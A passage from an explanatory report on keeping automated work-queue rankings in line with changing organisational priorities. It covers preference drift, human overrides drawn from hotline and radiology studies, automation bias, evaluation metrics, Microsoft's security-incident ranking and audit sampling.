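| Keep learning, always choose the current favourite | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

When the preferences of three quarters of the people were inverted, a model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than choosing at random. When no preferences were inverted, PEARL scored 0.681 and the simple method of choosing the current favourite scored 0.684, so selective forgetting lowered the score very little.

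The comparison puts sliding windows at a disadvantage. The largest window held 1,000 interactions, fewer than one per person, so it discarded nearly everything about each individual. A window of that size wouldn't have this problem on a team with five reviewers.

PEARL's advantage also took time to appear. The scores come from ten passes through the same interactions, but managers won't answer the same questions ten times. After one pass, with half the people inverted, PEARL led the simple method by only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. With a quarter inverted, it was 1.3 points behind.

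The test also doesn't fully match the argument. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that a person usually changes some preferences and keeps others, but the test inverts all of a person's ratings at once. It therefore shows the value of forgetting about some people, and only indirectly the value of forgetting some of one person's preferences.

A team that knows what changed can give less weight to only the outdated comparisons, without such a program. It labels each comparison with the features on which the two items differ, then discounts those that involve the changed feature. For example, if the importance of security exposure changed and the items differ in it in 250 of the 400 old comparisons, the team discounts those 250 and keeps the other 150 at full weight.

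### What the theory guarantees

Mathematicians call this the dueling bandits problem. In each round, a program picks two options to compare and learns which one wins. Its regret is the total amount by which its choices fall short of some benchmark.

The choice of benchmark matters when preferences change. *ANACONDA* (2022) gives an example in which one option is best for the first half of the rounds and another is best for the second. A program that always picks one of these options can compare well with any other fixed choice, even though it is wrong half the time. Dynamic regret counts these mistakes because it compares each choice with the best option in that round.

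*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) gives a method whose dynamic regret, or total shortfall, grows roughly as √(S × K × T), where S is the number of times preferences switch, K the number of options and T the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round is therefore about √(S × K ÷ T). It shrinks as comparisons accumulate if switches become rarer relative to them, and quadrupling the number of switches doubles it.

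For continuous drift, the bound is about V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the total amount of change. If preferences drift at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T, and the bound on the average shortfall does not shrink to zero. Saha and Gupta also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. A program can therefore keep up with occasional changes if it gets enough answers, but under constant drift it may always lag somewhat behind.

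These guarantees hold even for the worst possible sequence of changes, but they assume that the program chooses the pairs and receives an answer reflecting current preferences in every round. They also apply to finding good options rather than ordering a whole queue, and they treat the options as unrelated. For 200 items, one switch and ten comparisons a week for a year, the formula gives an average shortfall of about 0.62, leaving out constants. This exceeds the largest possible shortfall, 0.5, so the guarantee rules nothing out at this scale.

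A ranking based on features needs fewer comparisons, because each one provides information about many items. *Right Now, Wrong Then* gives a guaranteed bound on the error of such models. For a given amount of drift, halving that bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times in standard results for stable preferences. The guarantee requires comparisons from every period and a known limit on the total drift, and no organisation knows that limit. The paper's recommended discount rate still offers some guidance. If preferences drift four times as fast, older comparisons should be discounted about twice as much per period.

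### Noise, newcomers and emergencies

None of these methods reveals why people's answers changed. Before altering the ranking, the team should rule out some other causes.

A change in priorities moves a type of item in one direction, whereas random errors in reviewers' answers tend to move it both up and down. Suppose reviewers contradict the ranking of security items 15 times in a month, and 12 of those answers move the items up. If up and down were equally likely, 12 or more answers would move them up less than 2% of the time. A team that checks many features this way will find a few such patterns by chance, so it should confirm the result by asking reviewers new questions.

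A new reviewer can produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. If existing reviewers put security first 30% of the time and a newcomer does so 70% of the time, the overall rate rises to 50% once she supplies half the answers. The team can check for this by comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones, and by giving the newcomer some questions her colleagues have already answered. Whether her view should change the ranking depends on her authority. A reviewer's accuracy can also change, which looks like drift in that person's answers.

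Reviewers' rankings may also change because the facts have changed. If attackers have become more active, reviewers may move security items up while considering a break-in just as bad as before. To help separate the two causes, reviewers compare the same ten pairs of written cases every quarter, with the probabilities and consequences stated and unchanged. If their answers change, new facts about the items in the queue can't be the reason.

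Temporary emergencies need separate treatment because the old priorities will return. Suppose an attack lasts four weeks, and the program treats the judgements made during it like any others. With a four-week half-life, those judgements carry half of the total weight when the attack ends, a quarter four weeks later and an eighth four weeks after that, so the queue would favour emergency work for two months afterwards.

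It is better to enter an emergency as a temporary value with an end date, and to label the judgements made during it so that they don't affect the permanent weights. Run and Ding point out that old evidence can become useful again when earlier conditions return. That is a good reason to archive judgements instead of deleting them, since the labelled ones could be a starting point in the next attack.

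### When to review

Scheduled reviews catch drift that nobody reports. At the bank described by Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, executives set targets once a year, and managers meet data scientists, auditors and ethics staff each quarter to reconsider how much weight each target gets. Every day or week, a manager checks the results and an auditor samples recent decisions. Nobody tested whether these are the right intervals, but it seems sensible to make small checks often and reconsider values less often.

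The software team could collect its ten random comparisons every week. Once a quarter, the managers could read a written description of the current trade-offs, look at the top of the queue, and confirm or change the values.

Some events call for a review before the next quarterly meeting. The team can agree in advance to review the ranking the same day if there is a breach, a new law, a change of management or the loss of a large customer. A written list helps because people dealing with a crisis are unlikely to think of the ranking's weights.

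Rising disagreement should also lead to a review, but not to an automatic update. When five of the week's ten comparisons contradict the ranking, the team asks another 20 questions over the next few days, including some that the same people have answered before. It then checks whether noise, newcomers, changed facts or emergencies explain the disagreement. If the disagreement persists and none of these explains it, the team takes the evidence to the managers, who can announce a new value. The team can then treat the drift as a declared change.

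Judgements should have expiry dates as well. An ordinary comparison might count for a year and an emergency value for two weeks, unless somebody renews them. Before a batch expires, the program should show which of this week's ten items would change without it, so that reviewers can reconsider those judgements first. If too few judgements remain, the team should return to the last weights the managers approved, because refitting on a handful of answers would make the ranking erratic.

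The managers' own values also need review dates. Otherwise, a break-in could still count for 120 points three years after the breach because nobody has asked them about it since.

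## When people overrule the ranking

People also show that they disagree with a ranking by working in a different order, without waiting for a question or a review. These overrides are easy to collect because the ticket system already records who started which item and when. But some overrides may not be corrections that the model should learn from.

Suppose the manager's two corrections have brought both weights to about 0.66, so the login hole (item A) ranks above the billing fault (item B). A developer with ten minutes left before lunch fixes the misspelt menu label (item C) instead of starting on A. If the program treats this as "C before A" and takes its usual step of 0.5, the revenue weight falls to 0.62 and the security weight to 0.36. A now scores 0.45 and B 0.54, so the billing fault ranks above the login hole again. The developer's spelling fix has reversed the manager's two corrections,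 even though she had no view on security.

### What an override can mean

Someone may overrule the ranking because they have information the model lacks, goals have changed, or another order suits them, or they may do it by mistake. The log entry looks the same in all four cases, although the circumstances of the override usually differ.

A person who overrides the ranking because they have extra information can normally say what it is, for example that a customer phoned to say their warehouse has stopped. The override affects one bug, or a few to which the same information applies, and colleagues who hear the reason tend to agree.

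When a goal changes, people consistently overrule the ranking in the same direction, just as reviewers' answers consistently lean one way. They agree on the facts, and the reasons they give mention a goal. The pattern often starts on the date of an event, such as the breach.

Overrides made for convenience depend more on the person than on the item. People move up items that are quick, familiar or similar to the last one, and the pattern disappears when somebody else is on duty. Pay can also lead people to overrule the ranking. According to Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*, researchers at West Virginia University found that radiologists working remotely for hospitals appear to choose lucrative scans over more urgent ones. One of the researchers told Imaging Technology News that these radiologists often earn a fee per scan however long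 it takes, while those inside hospitals usually draw a salary. A ranking fitted to the remote radiologists' choices would partly reflect the fee schedule.

People often reverse a mistake within minutes, or decide the other way when they see the same case again.

These signs can be misleading. A developer who always takes short jobs first may be avoiding hard work, but she may also have a fair objection if the ranking ignores effort.

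### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best evidence that overrides reflect human knowledge comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Two models produce the score by predicting whether the authorities will place the child outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the program flags the call, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

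Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were returning zeros in place of real values, so some of the scores were wrong. Researchers could not ethically show workers false scores in real abuse cases, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the score that each call should have had, then compared calls that had shown similar scores, some correct and some wrong. Workers who followed the score blindly would have investigated both groups equally often.

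In the 11,802 cases studied, from August 2016 to December 2017, workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the rest. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low and 15% of the others. Workers sent 66% of all flagged calls for investigation, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, they treated calls whose score was too high much like correctly scored ones.

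The workers investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after the launch. Among calls that deserved a flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, so they were not just ignoring the tool either.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the fault did not affect calls at random. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a longer paper with the same main title, could partly predict the errors from the features of a case. They therefore compared calls with the same correct score, adjusting for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. Underestimated calls had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated and, once investigated, about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. These families were apparently at greater risk than even the correct score indicated, so the workers may have heard something worrying on the phone without ever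 noticing that the displayed score was wrong. Either way, their overrides contained information that the displayed score lacked.

The longer paper is also less reassuring about mistaken flags. Workers investigated mistakenly flagged calls more often than similar calls without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. The flag may have swayed some workers, but there were too few mistakenly flagged calls (41) to be sure.

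Overrides also narrowed a racial gap in investigations. If the county had chosen only the cases with the highest displayed scores, it would have investigated 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases. The workers, who considered the score alongside other things they knew, investigated 62% and 53%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers could correct the scores because they had heard the call and could open the original records, which had the correct values. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. New staff may do less well, which is one way an organisation could lose its ability to set priorities without a model. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of this hotline, found that senior workers chose to investigate more often than junior and temporary workers did when cases and scores were similar. So, as with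 new reviewers, a change in the override rate may only reflect who is on shift.

A correct override can still be a bad reason to change the model's weights. The remedy for the hotline's wrong scores was to repair the queries. If the county had instead retrained the model on the workers' overrides, the weights would have shifted to make up for the false zeros, and they would have been wrong again once somebody fixed the queries.

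### Radiologists who left the queue order

Overrides look much worse in *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018), a study of 2.4 million radiological diagnoses. Each doctor had a queue of scans and could either take the first one or pick another. The doctors tended to move forward scans that resembled the one they had just read and scans they expected to finish quickly. They left the order more often as they gained experience.

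Doctors may behave differently on days full of hard cases, so comparing their reading speeds in and out of order would not show whether leaving the order helped. But scans reached their queues at random, so whether a quick or similar scan was waiting was partly luck. Ibanez and colleagues used this randomness to separate the effect of leaving the order from other influences on speed.

Reading scans out of order slowed the doctors down. In one robustness check from the online appendix by Ibanez and colleagues, a doctor with almost no experience took about 8% longer over a scan picked out of turn. The slowdown was about 12% if the scan was the one expected to be quickest, and about 6% if it was the same type as the previous one. It was smaller for experienced doctors. Health Imaging quotes the researchers' estimate that keeping to the order would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual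 profits by 3%.

The likely cause is the time it takes to look through a queue and choose. Grouping similar scans did raise productivity when the scans reached the doctor already grouped.

The hotline and radiology results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The hotline study examined whether decisions matched the risk to a child, not how long workers took. The radiology study measured speed, and its finding doesn't show whether the most urgent patients came first. Searching the queue for a suspected stroke may save a patient even though it takes the doctor an extra minute.

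The two groups also based their overrides on different information. Call workers knew things about a family that were directly relevant to its need for help. Radiologists who chose the quickest scan knew how long it would take, which has little to do with how long the patient can wait. A model trained on these radiologists' choices would learn to put quick scans first.

For the software team, this suggests letting people move an item up when they know something about it, but not expecting everyone to re-sort the list each morning. The program can group similar bugs itself, so that developers benefit from the grouping without having to search for similar bugs.

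### When nobody objects

People who can overrule a ranking may not do so when they should. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation, such as fixing a trivial bug because it ranks first. It also leads to errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them, such as never opening a serious bug ranked 180th.

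Recent experiments have found errors of commission in a modest share of cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 560 assessments, they switched to the system's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse.

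*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at the military academy at West Point. The rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. The cadets did not show a similar advantage in accepting good advice.

People who know and care about the task may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. An experiment on people with no stake or expertise in the task therefore probably overstates how readily a software team would follow a bad ranking of its own bugs.

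Neither of the 2026 experiments observed people doing their daily work, so the hotline is still the better guide to a live queue, although its data end in 2017. None of this evidence covers the most dangerous case, where nobody looks at a low-ranked item, as may happen to number 180 in a list of 200 bugs. The cadet experiment could not test errors of omission, and the medical experts looked at every sample. Hotline workers considered every call whatever its score, so they could catch those scored too low.

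A low override rate, like the one in Microsoft's data, can mean that people agree with the ranking or that they looked only at the top of it.

Design also affects how often people object. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Design may have played a part in the case of the hotline's mistaken flags, because a worker had to find a supervisor before declining an investigation. Requiring workers to give a reason would discourage them less than requiring them to get permission.

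### Experts whose accuracy changes

The quality of an override depends on the person's judgement, which can vary within a single day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

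Like the question-answering system that Saketos and colleagues studied, the program that Mou and colleagues built can pass cases to an expert. This approach is called learning to defer, and earlier versions usually assume that the expert's accuracy is constant. Mou and colleagues' program uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward along a sequence of cases. The network learns during training how accuracy tends to change over a session, and it also receives feedback in use on whether the expert's latest answer was right.

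The main test used image recognition and simulated experts, whose accuracy followed that of three real crowd workers over a 50-step session. Compared with a system that ignored time, the new system raised the combined accuracy of program and expert from 90.4% to 93.7%, 91.5% to 93.7%, and 93.9% to 94.8%. Replaying the workers' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest was not distinguishable from chance.

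Without feedback, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 percentage points, because the typical pattern learned in training already accounted for most of the accuracy. Feedback helped more when an expert departed from that pattern. It raised accuracy by up to 0.58 points when the expert's own accuracy suddenly dropped by 15 points.

Delaying feedback reduced its benefit more than making some of it inaccurate. For the worker with the largest benefit, the gain fell from 0.36 points to 0.15 when results arrived only every ten steps, and to 0.27 when 30% of the results were wrong. These differences are rough, since the standard error on the 0.36 figure alone is 0.21.

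The gains are also larger than most teams should expect. Of 2,571 workers, 18 lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session, and Mou and colleagues picked their three workers from those 18. In a second test, on chest X-rays, they deliberately exaggerated the drift.

More importantly, this method assumes that each case has a fixed right answer, but the right answer can change when priorities do. Suppose a manager starts putting security first after a breach, and the program checks her choices against labels from before it. Her measured accuracy would drop sharply, and the program would stop consulting her just when her answers mattered most.

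The software team can still use the idea for overrides that make a factual claim, such as "attackers will find this hole soon". It can give such claims less influence at times of day when they have often proved wrong. For a statement of values, asking again is a better safeguard. If a manager triples the value of a break-in at the end of a night shift, the program can apply the change at once and ask her to confirm it the next day. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of people's accuracy to monitor them, and recommend using such records only to decide when to defer.

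### A procedure for overrides

The person's decision should take effect immediately. A developer who wants to work on a different bug starts on it, and the program moves that bug to the top without changing the weights. If the override would break a fixed rule, such as a legal deadline, a colleague can review it the same day, but the developer shouldn't have to wait for the model or for a meeting.

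The program then asks for a reason, with a few options to click and room for a line of text. It stores the answer with the order on the screen, the scores, the time, the person's role and the items she looked at before choosing. The reason determines what the team changes:

| Reason | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| I know something about this item | A customer's warehouse has stopped | The item's data, or the list of features if the same fact keeps coming up |
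| The data are wrong | A public server has a security exposure of 0 | The faulty source, followed by new scores for all affected items |
| This kind of work matters more now | A regulator has started asking about privacy | The values, once someone with authority agrees |
| It suited my time or skills | Ten minutes were left before lunch | Nothing in the ranking, though a separate list of short jobs may help |
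| Mistake, or no reason | A click on the wrong row | Nothing |

Only overrides made for the third reason should change the weights that represent priorities. The system would log the spelling fix before lunch as a convenience and keep ranking A above B.

People won't always give their real reason. Someone who picks scans for the fee will rarely admit it, and can call them urgent instead. The team can compare stated reasons with the pattern of choices. If the items one person calls urgent are nearly all quick ones, a colleague can judge how urgent a sample of them is compared with the items that person skipped, without knowing which were which.

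Outcomes can also help check factual claims. Suppose developers move 30 security holes up the ranking in a quarter because they expect attackers to find them soon. The server logs later contain attempts to exploit nine of these holes, and two of 30 others that had similar scores but weren't moved. If the developers had no extra information, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur only about 2% of the time. The team should find out what the developers noticed and add it to the ranking model as a feature.

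Attack attempts are a better measure here than break-ins, because attackers can probe for a hole whether or not somebody has fixed it. Counting break-ins would have been misleading, since fixing a hole early prevents the break-in that would have proved the developer right. Researchers studying the hotline had a similar problem, because they could see which families received services only among those the county had investigated.

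The comparison should include the items that had to wait. Kellogg Insight's *AI takes on triage* describes work by Gurvich and Van Mieghem on ordering patients by their chest X-rays. An algorithm that assigned priorities directly from the image led to a lower total cost of waiting than one that diagnosed the patient first. Van Mieghem explains that the aim is to limit the cost of making the wrong patient wait too long, rather than to diagnose accurately. By that standard, a developer who rightly judges a bug to be serious still makes a poor override if moving it up delays three worse bugs by a day.

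A team can't settle a disagreement about values by looking at outcomes. When, say, five overrides by at least two people cite the same new aim, the team can show the managers those overrides and the items that would move if the aim were added to the ranking. If the managers agree, they set a new value. If they refuse, they should tell the people who made the overrides, who may otherwise keep working towards an aim that the organisation has rejected.

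Overrides that people attribute to bad data deserve a quick look, even when there are only a few. The hotline's tool showed workers a score but none of the values behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying those values might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records. Linking each value to its source would make it easier to check both the values and the records. Until someone traces such a fault, only the people handling the cases can limit the harm, as the call workers did for families whose scores were too low.

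## Testing whether the ranking matches current priorities

Overrides reveal mistakes only where someone looks at an item and disagrees with its place. To test how well the whole ranking matches the organisation's current priorities, a team has to compare it with a ranking that people made without the model's help.

### Making a reference ordering

A reference ordering starts from a written statement of current priorities, because reviewers without one rely on their own assumptions. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), eight researchers judged how relevant texts were to web searches that came with no explanation. For a search about dysarthria (a speech disorder) in cerebral palsy, one judge imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. Another imagined someone with medical knowledge and rejected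 nearly every text. Agreement on that search was barely better than chance.

The statement also needs a date. If the software team tests against an ordering from before the breach, a model that still ranks the billing fault above the login hole gets that pair right, and an updated model gets it wrong.

Reviewers then go through the whole queue, which takes longer than checking only the model's top 30 but lets them catch a serious bug the model ranked 180th. The experts who reviewed full queues for Freitas and colleagues picked 20 incidents from each, using a fixed rubric that covered urgency, business impact, signs of a continuing attack, how far it had spread, sensitive machines, and whether anyone had already contained it. At three minutes per bug, reviewing 200 bugs takes ten hours, so the software team might do this once each quarter and again after any announced change.

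The reviewers shouldn't see the scores or the model's order, so the team should shuffle the items before the sweep. Ideally, the reviewers also haven't worked from the list recently. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for security analysts, acknowledges that the analysts who used the assistant could not judge its accuracy independently because its reasoning had influenced them. It suggests hiring outside analysts to redo some tickets.

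### Precision at K and Kendall's tau

Suppose experts rank ten bugs from 1 to 10, and the team has time for three. Precision at K is the share of the model's top K items that are also in the experts' top K. Here K is 3.

Kendall's tau compares every pair of items:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Ten items make 45 pairs. Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Three possible rankings show how far the two measures can diverge:

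| Ranking | Order, using the experts' numbers | Precision at 3 | Pairs in the opposite order | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 67% | 1 | 0.96 |
| Y | 1, 2, 3, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 100% | 21 | 0.07 |
| Z | 10, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 67% | 9 | 0.60 |

Ranking X has one harmless swap, which lowers its precision by a third. Ranking Y lists exactly the right work for this week, but if the team continues down the list, it will fix the least important bug next. Ranking Z has the same precision as X even though it puts the least important bug first. A team should therefore check which items the model wrongly included, as well as the percentages.

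Freitas and colleagues reported only precision, because analysts need the right incidents near the top and the exact order of those incidents matters less. They could average over many queues, but the software team has only one. If eight of its top ten items are right in a single week, the model's long-run precision could easily be 60% or 90%. Ten weekly tests with 80 of 100 items right would narrow the range to roughly 72–88%, if the weeks were independent.

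### How far reviewers agree

At least two reviewers should rank the same queue separately, because their level of agreement limits what the test can show. If the two reviewers' top ten lists share eight items, a model that shares eight items with one reviewer agrees with that reviewer as well as the other reviewer does. A rise from eight to nine may only mean that the model has learned one reviewer's personal preferences.

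Agreement can be low even among specialists. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a trial of an early version of SSVC, the decision tree for software flaws, in which six analysts assessed nine flaws using the same evidence. The trial measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.81 for whether attackers were already exploiting the flaw, but only 0.15 for how much the flaw would harm the organisation's mission. For the final priority, kappa was 0.23 when the analysts acted as a software supplier and 0.30 when they acted as a user.

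The mission question had five possible answers and the exploitation question had three, which accounts for some of the gap in agreement. But five of the six analysts had written the system, and all six had discussed their differences before the final count, so analysts elsewhere might agree even less. CERT/CC made about ten changes after the trial and did not repeat it.

Coarser judgements may be more reliable. When experts scored business ideas for *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), their exact scores often agreed no better than chance, but their top halves overlapped more. Part of that difference comes from how agreement was measured, since two random halves would share about a third of their combined items. The result is still a reason to ask reviewers for a top ten before a full order.

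Disagreement between reviewers distorts a model's absolute score more than it distorts comparisons between models. Parry and colleagues treated their judges' grades as if a search engine had produced them and scored them against the original judges' grades. The new grades scored 0.81, where 1 is a perfect order, and the best systems were already close to that. But ranking dozens of search systems by the new grades gave similar results to ranking them by the old ones, with a tau of 0.88 to 0.90. Some systems based on large language models changed rank a lot, so a narrow win for one model over another is weak evidence.

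A model can agree with a reviewer more often than people agree with each other. An earlier study by Voorhees put the practical limit for search at 65% precision while finding 65% of the relevant documents, but Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, note reports of document-review software that did considerably better. This is probably because the software learns from a reviewer's feedback, and a model trained on one person's answers can match her more closely than a colleague does. For a shared queue, the team should therefore test the model against reviewers whose answers it did not use for training.

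### How Microsoft tested its ranking

Microsoft's evaluation is the most thorough one available for a work queue. The 1,000 customer organisations represented different regions, industries and queue sizes, and each queue held at least 50 incidents from at least ten different detectors. The researchers also tested simpler versions of the ranking, which show how much each part contributes:

| Order | Precision at 5 | Precision at 10 | Precision at 20 |
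|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 37.1% | 46.7% | 59.4% |
| Severity label | 53.1% | 52.1% | 54.1% |
| Rarity and repetition of signals | 77.5% | 78.6% | 80.3% |
| The same, with a cap on signals per alert | 78.1% | 79.3% | 81.0% |
| The same, with expert multipliers instead of the cap | 87.1% | 90.3% | 94.4% |
| Full system | 89.2% | 92.8% | 96.9% |

The cap keeps only the three rarest signals of each type in an alert, so that an alert with dozens of labels doesn't dominate the queue. The cap adds little by itself, but the multipliers that security researchers set by hand add 11.7 points at K = 10. Much of the system's advantage over a purely statistical score therefore comes from human judgement about which signals matter.

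Security researchers also made the reference orderings. If they share the views of the colleagues who set the multipliers, those shared views raise the ranking's score. They applied the same rubric to all 1,000 organisations, so 92.8% measures agreement with a general expert view of urgency, which a bank or hospital with unusual priorities might not share. Freitas and colleagues published no figure for agreement between reviewers, so it is unclear how much the ranking could still improve.

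The result also depends on tuning. On 261 other queues, the researchers varied how quickly repeats of a signal stop adding to the score. Raising that setting from 1.5 to 2.0, the highest value they tried, increased precision at ten from 78.4% to 91.3%. They chose the setting before the main test, so the comparison is fair, but they warn that the best value may differ elsewhere.

Freitas and colleagues also released expert labels for 499 older queues in a public dataset called GUIDE. On those queues, the version with the cap but without multipliers reached 98.9%, compared with 79.3% on live queues. The older data come from a time with fewer custom and third-party detectors, and they caution against comparing the two figures directly. Still, the gap is a good reason not to judge a live ranking by its score on an old test.

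After launch, Microsoft surveyed 17 customers. They gave the feature 4.47 out of 5 for working as expected and 4.12 for overall satisfaction. Ten thought the scores reflected priority, six thought they partly did, and one did not think so. All 17 said the listed reasons helped them understand a score. The respondents chose to take part, and the researchers don't treat their answers as unbiased evidence.

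The engagement data are much larger but harder to interpret. Across 473,000 daily queues, Freitas and colleagues compared the top ten incidents under Microsoft's ranking with the top ten when ranked by severity. Analysts opened the alert details of Microsoft's picks 5.8% more often, and viewed details 17.5% more times in total. Where the lists differed, the gap in how often analysts opened an incident was 56.3%. But analysts saw Microsoft's picks at the top of the queue, and position bias alone could produce a gap like this. The researchers acknowledge the problem and claim no gain in productivity.

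### Why users keep the default order

Microsoft's ranking is the default order of the incident queue, and users kept that order in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions at 4,266 organisations. The count excludes queues with fewer than ten incidents and visits under ten seconds in which the user did nothing.

Like any low override rate, this one may reflect habit as much as agreement. It also doesn't show which incidents people chose, because an analyst can leave the order unchanged and still skip the first five incidents on the list.

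Randomising the default order would show how often users keep it out of habit. For a month, half the organisations would open their queue in severity order and half in the learned order, with the other order one click away. If about 97% of users keep whichever order they get, the original figure mostly reflects habit. If many users switch from severity to the learned order and few switch back, they prefer the learned order.

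People can prefer a ranking without checking it, so a second test should include deliberate errors. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, did this with Google search results. Students saw the results in the normal order, with the first two swapped, or completely reversed, while a camera tracked their eyes. They still strongly favoured high positions when clicking, even when those results were less relevant.

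*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany and got a different result. Position still affected where the students looked, but relevance determined what they clicked. Students shown the results in reverse order spent 37.6 seconds on the page, compared with 16.5 seconds for the normal order, which suggests they noticed something was wrong. Groups of about eight students are too small to overturn the earlier result, and a zoo's home page is easier to recognise than a serious security incident.

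A security team can safely run such a test on a training copy of its queue. The team puts a trivial incident in second place and an urgent one in fifteenth, then checks whether analysts find the urgent one early. If they do, their acceptance of the live ranking is good evidence that the ranking works. If they simply work down the list, the 97.4% figure is little evidence of its quality.

### Checking the bottom of the queue

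A team using precision at ten will miss an important item in place 180 unless reviewers sweep the whole queue, which is too slow to do every week. Between sweeps, the team can review an audit sample, a random selection of items that includes low-ranked ones. Such a sample is especially important if software acts on low scores. KQL Search's *Auto Close Low Priority Score Incidents* offers a script that closes any incident in Microsoft's system below a chosen score. The script tags the incidents it closes, so a team using it can at least draw its sample from them.

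Suppose 2% of low-ranked items are misplaced, meaning that a reviewer would have put them in this week's top ten. Each random check has a 98% chance of missing the problem, so the probability that n checks find at least one misplaced item is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If 2% of low-ranked items are misplaced, a team that checks 50 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one, so it would miss the problem about one time in three. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 149 checks, or seven and a half hours at three minutes each. If the team checks 149 items and finds none misplaced, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of low-ranked items are misplaced.

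Those figures assume a large queue. In the software team's queue, if four of the 190 bugs below the top ten were misplaced (about 2%), 100 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The team could do 20 checks a week for five weeks, as long as priorities stayed the same.

Lawyers face a similar problem when software decides which documents they read. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), reviewers can estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence by sampling 2,399 documents. Most teams only need to find out whether a problem exists, which takes much less work than estimating a rate that precisely.

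Repeating an audit until it comes out clean defeats its purpose. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that reviewers who test, do more work and test again tend to stop when a sample looks good by chance. If 2% of items are misplaced and the team's fixes don't help, there is a 74% chance that at least one of three 50-item audits will find no misplaced items. The team should set the number of audits in advance and count the results of every one.

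Auditors who know that every item they review was ranked low will expect trivia, so the team should mix in some high-ranked items. It can also sample more heavily from categories where a mistake would be serious. When an audit finds a misplaced item, the team should look for similar ones, because the model may lack a feature that would distinguish them.

### Cases whose order should change

A ranking can score well overall and still fail to reflect a new goal, because most pairs of items keep their order when priorities change. After a change is announced, and before anyone sees the new ranking, the team should write down some pairs that should swap places and some that should not. For example, the login hole should now come before the billing fault, while two billing faults should keep their order. The pairs that should not change reveal updates that go too far, as when the manager's two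 corrections also moved the weak encryption above the export crash.

Models that score text often fail this kind of test. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models, which score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. It pairs each of four answers in different styles with a request written to suit it, so the best answer changes with the request. Seven models preferred the right answer in 61% to 70% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Style is subtler than security, but a team that ranks tasks from a written goal shouldn't assume that the ranking reflects a new goal.

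### Rewording an item

Rewording a ticket without changing its content should not change its rank. A model that uses only numbers such as revenue passes this test automatically, but a language model that reads the ticket may fail it.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording answers can reverse a reward model's ranking of them. The researchers took pairs of chatbot answers in which people had marked one as less harmful, and kept the pairs that a reward model ordered correctly. They identified the words that most influenced the scores and had GPT-4o rephrase them, repeating this up to 15 times until the model's preference flipped. In three ordinary reward models, 38% to 53% of the correct preferences flipped.

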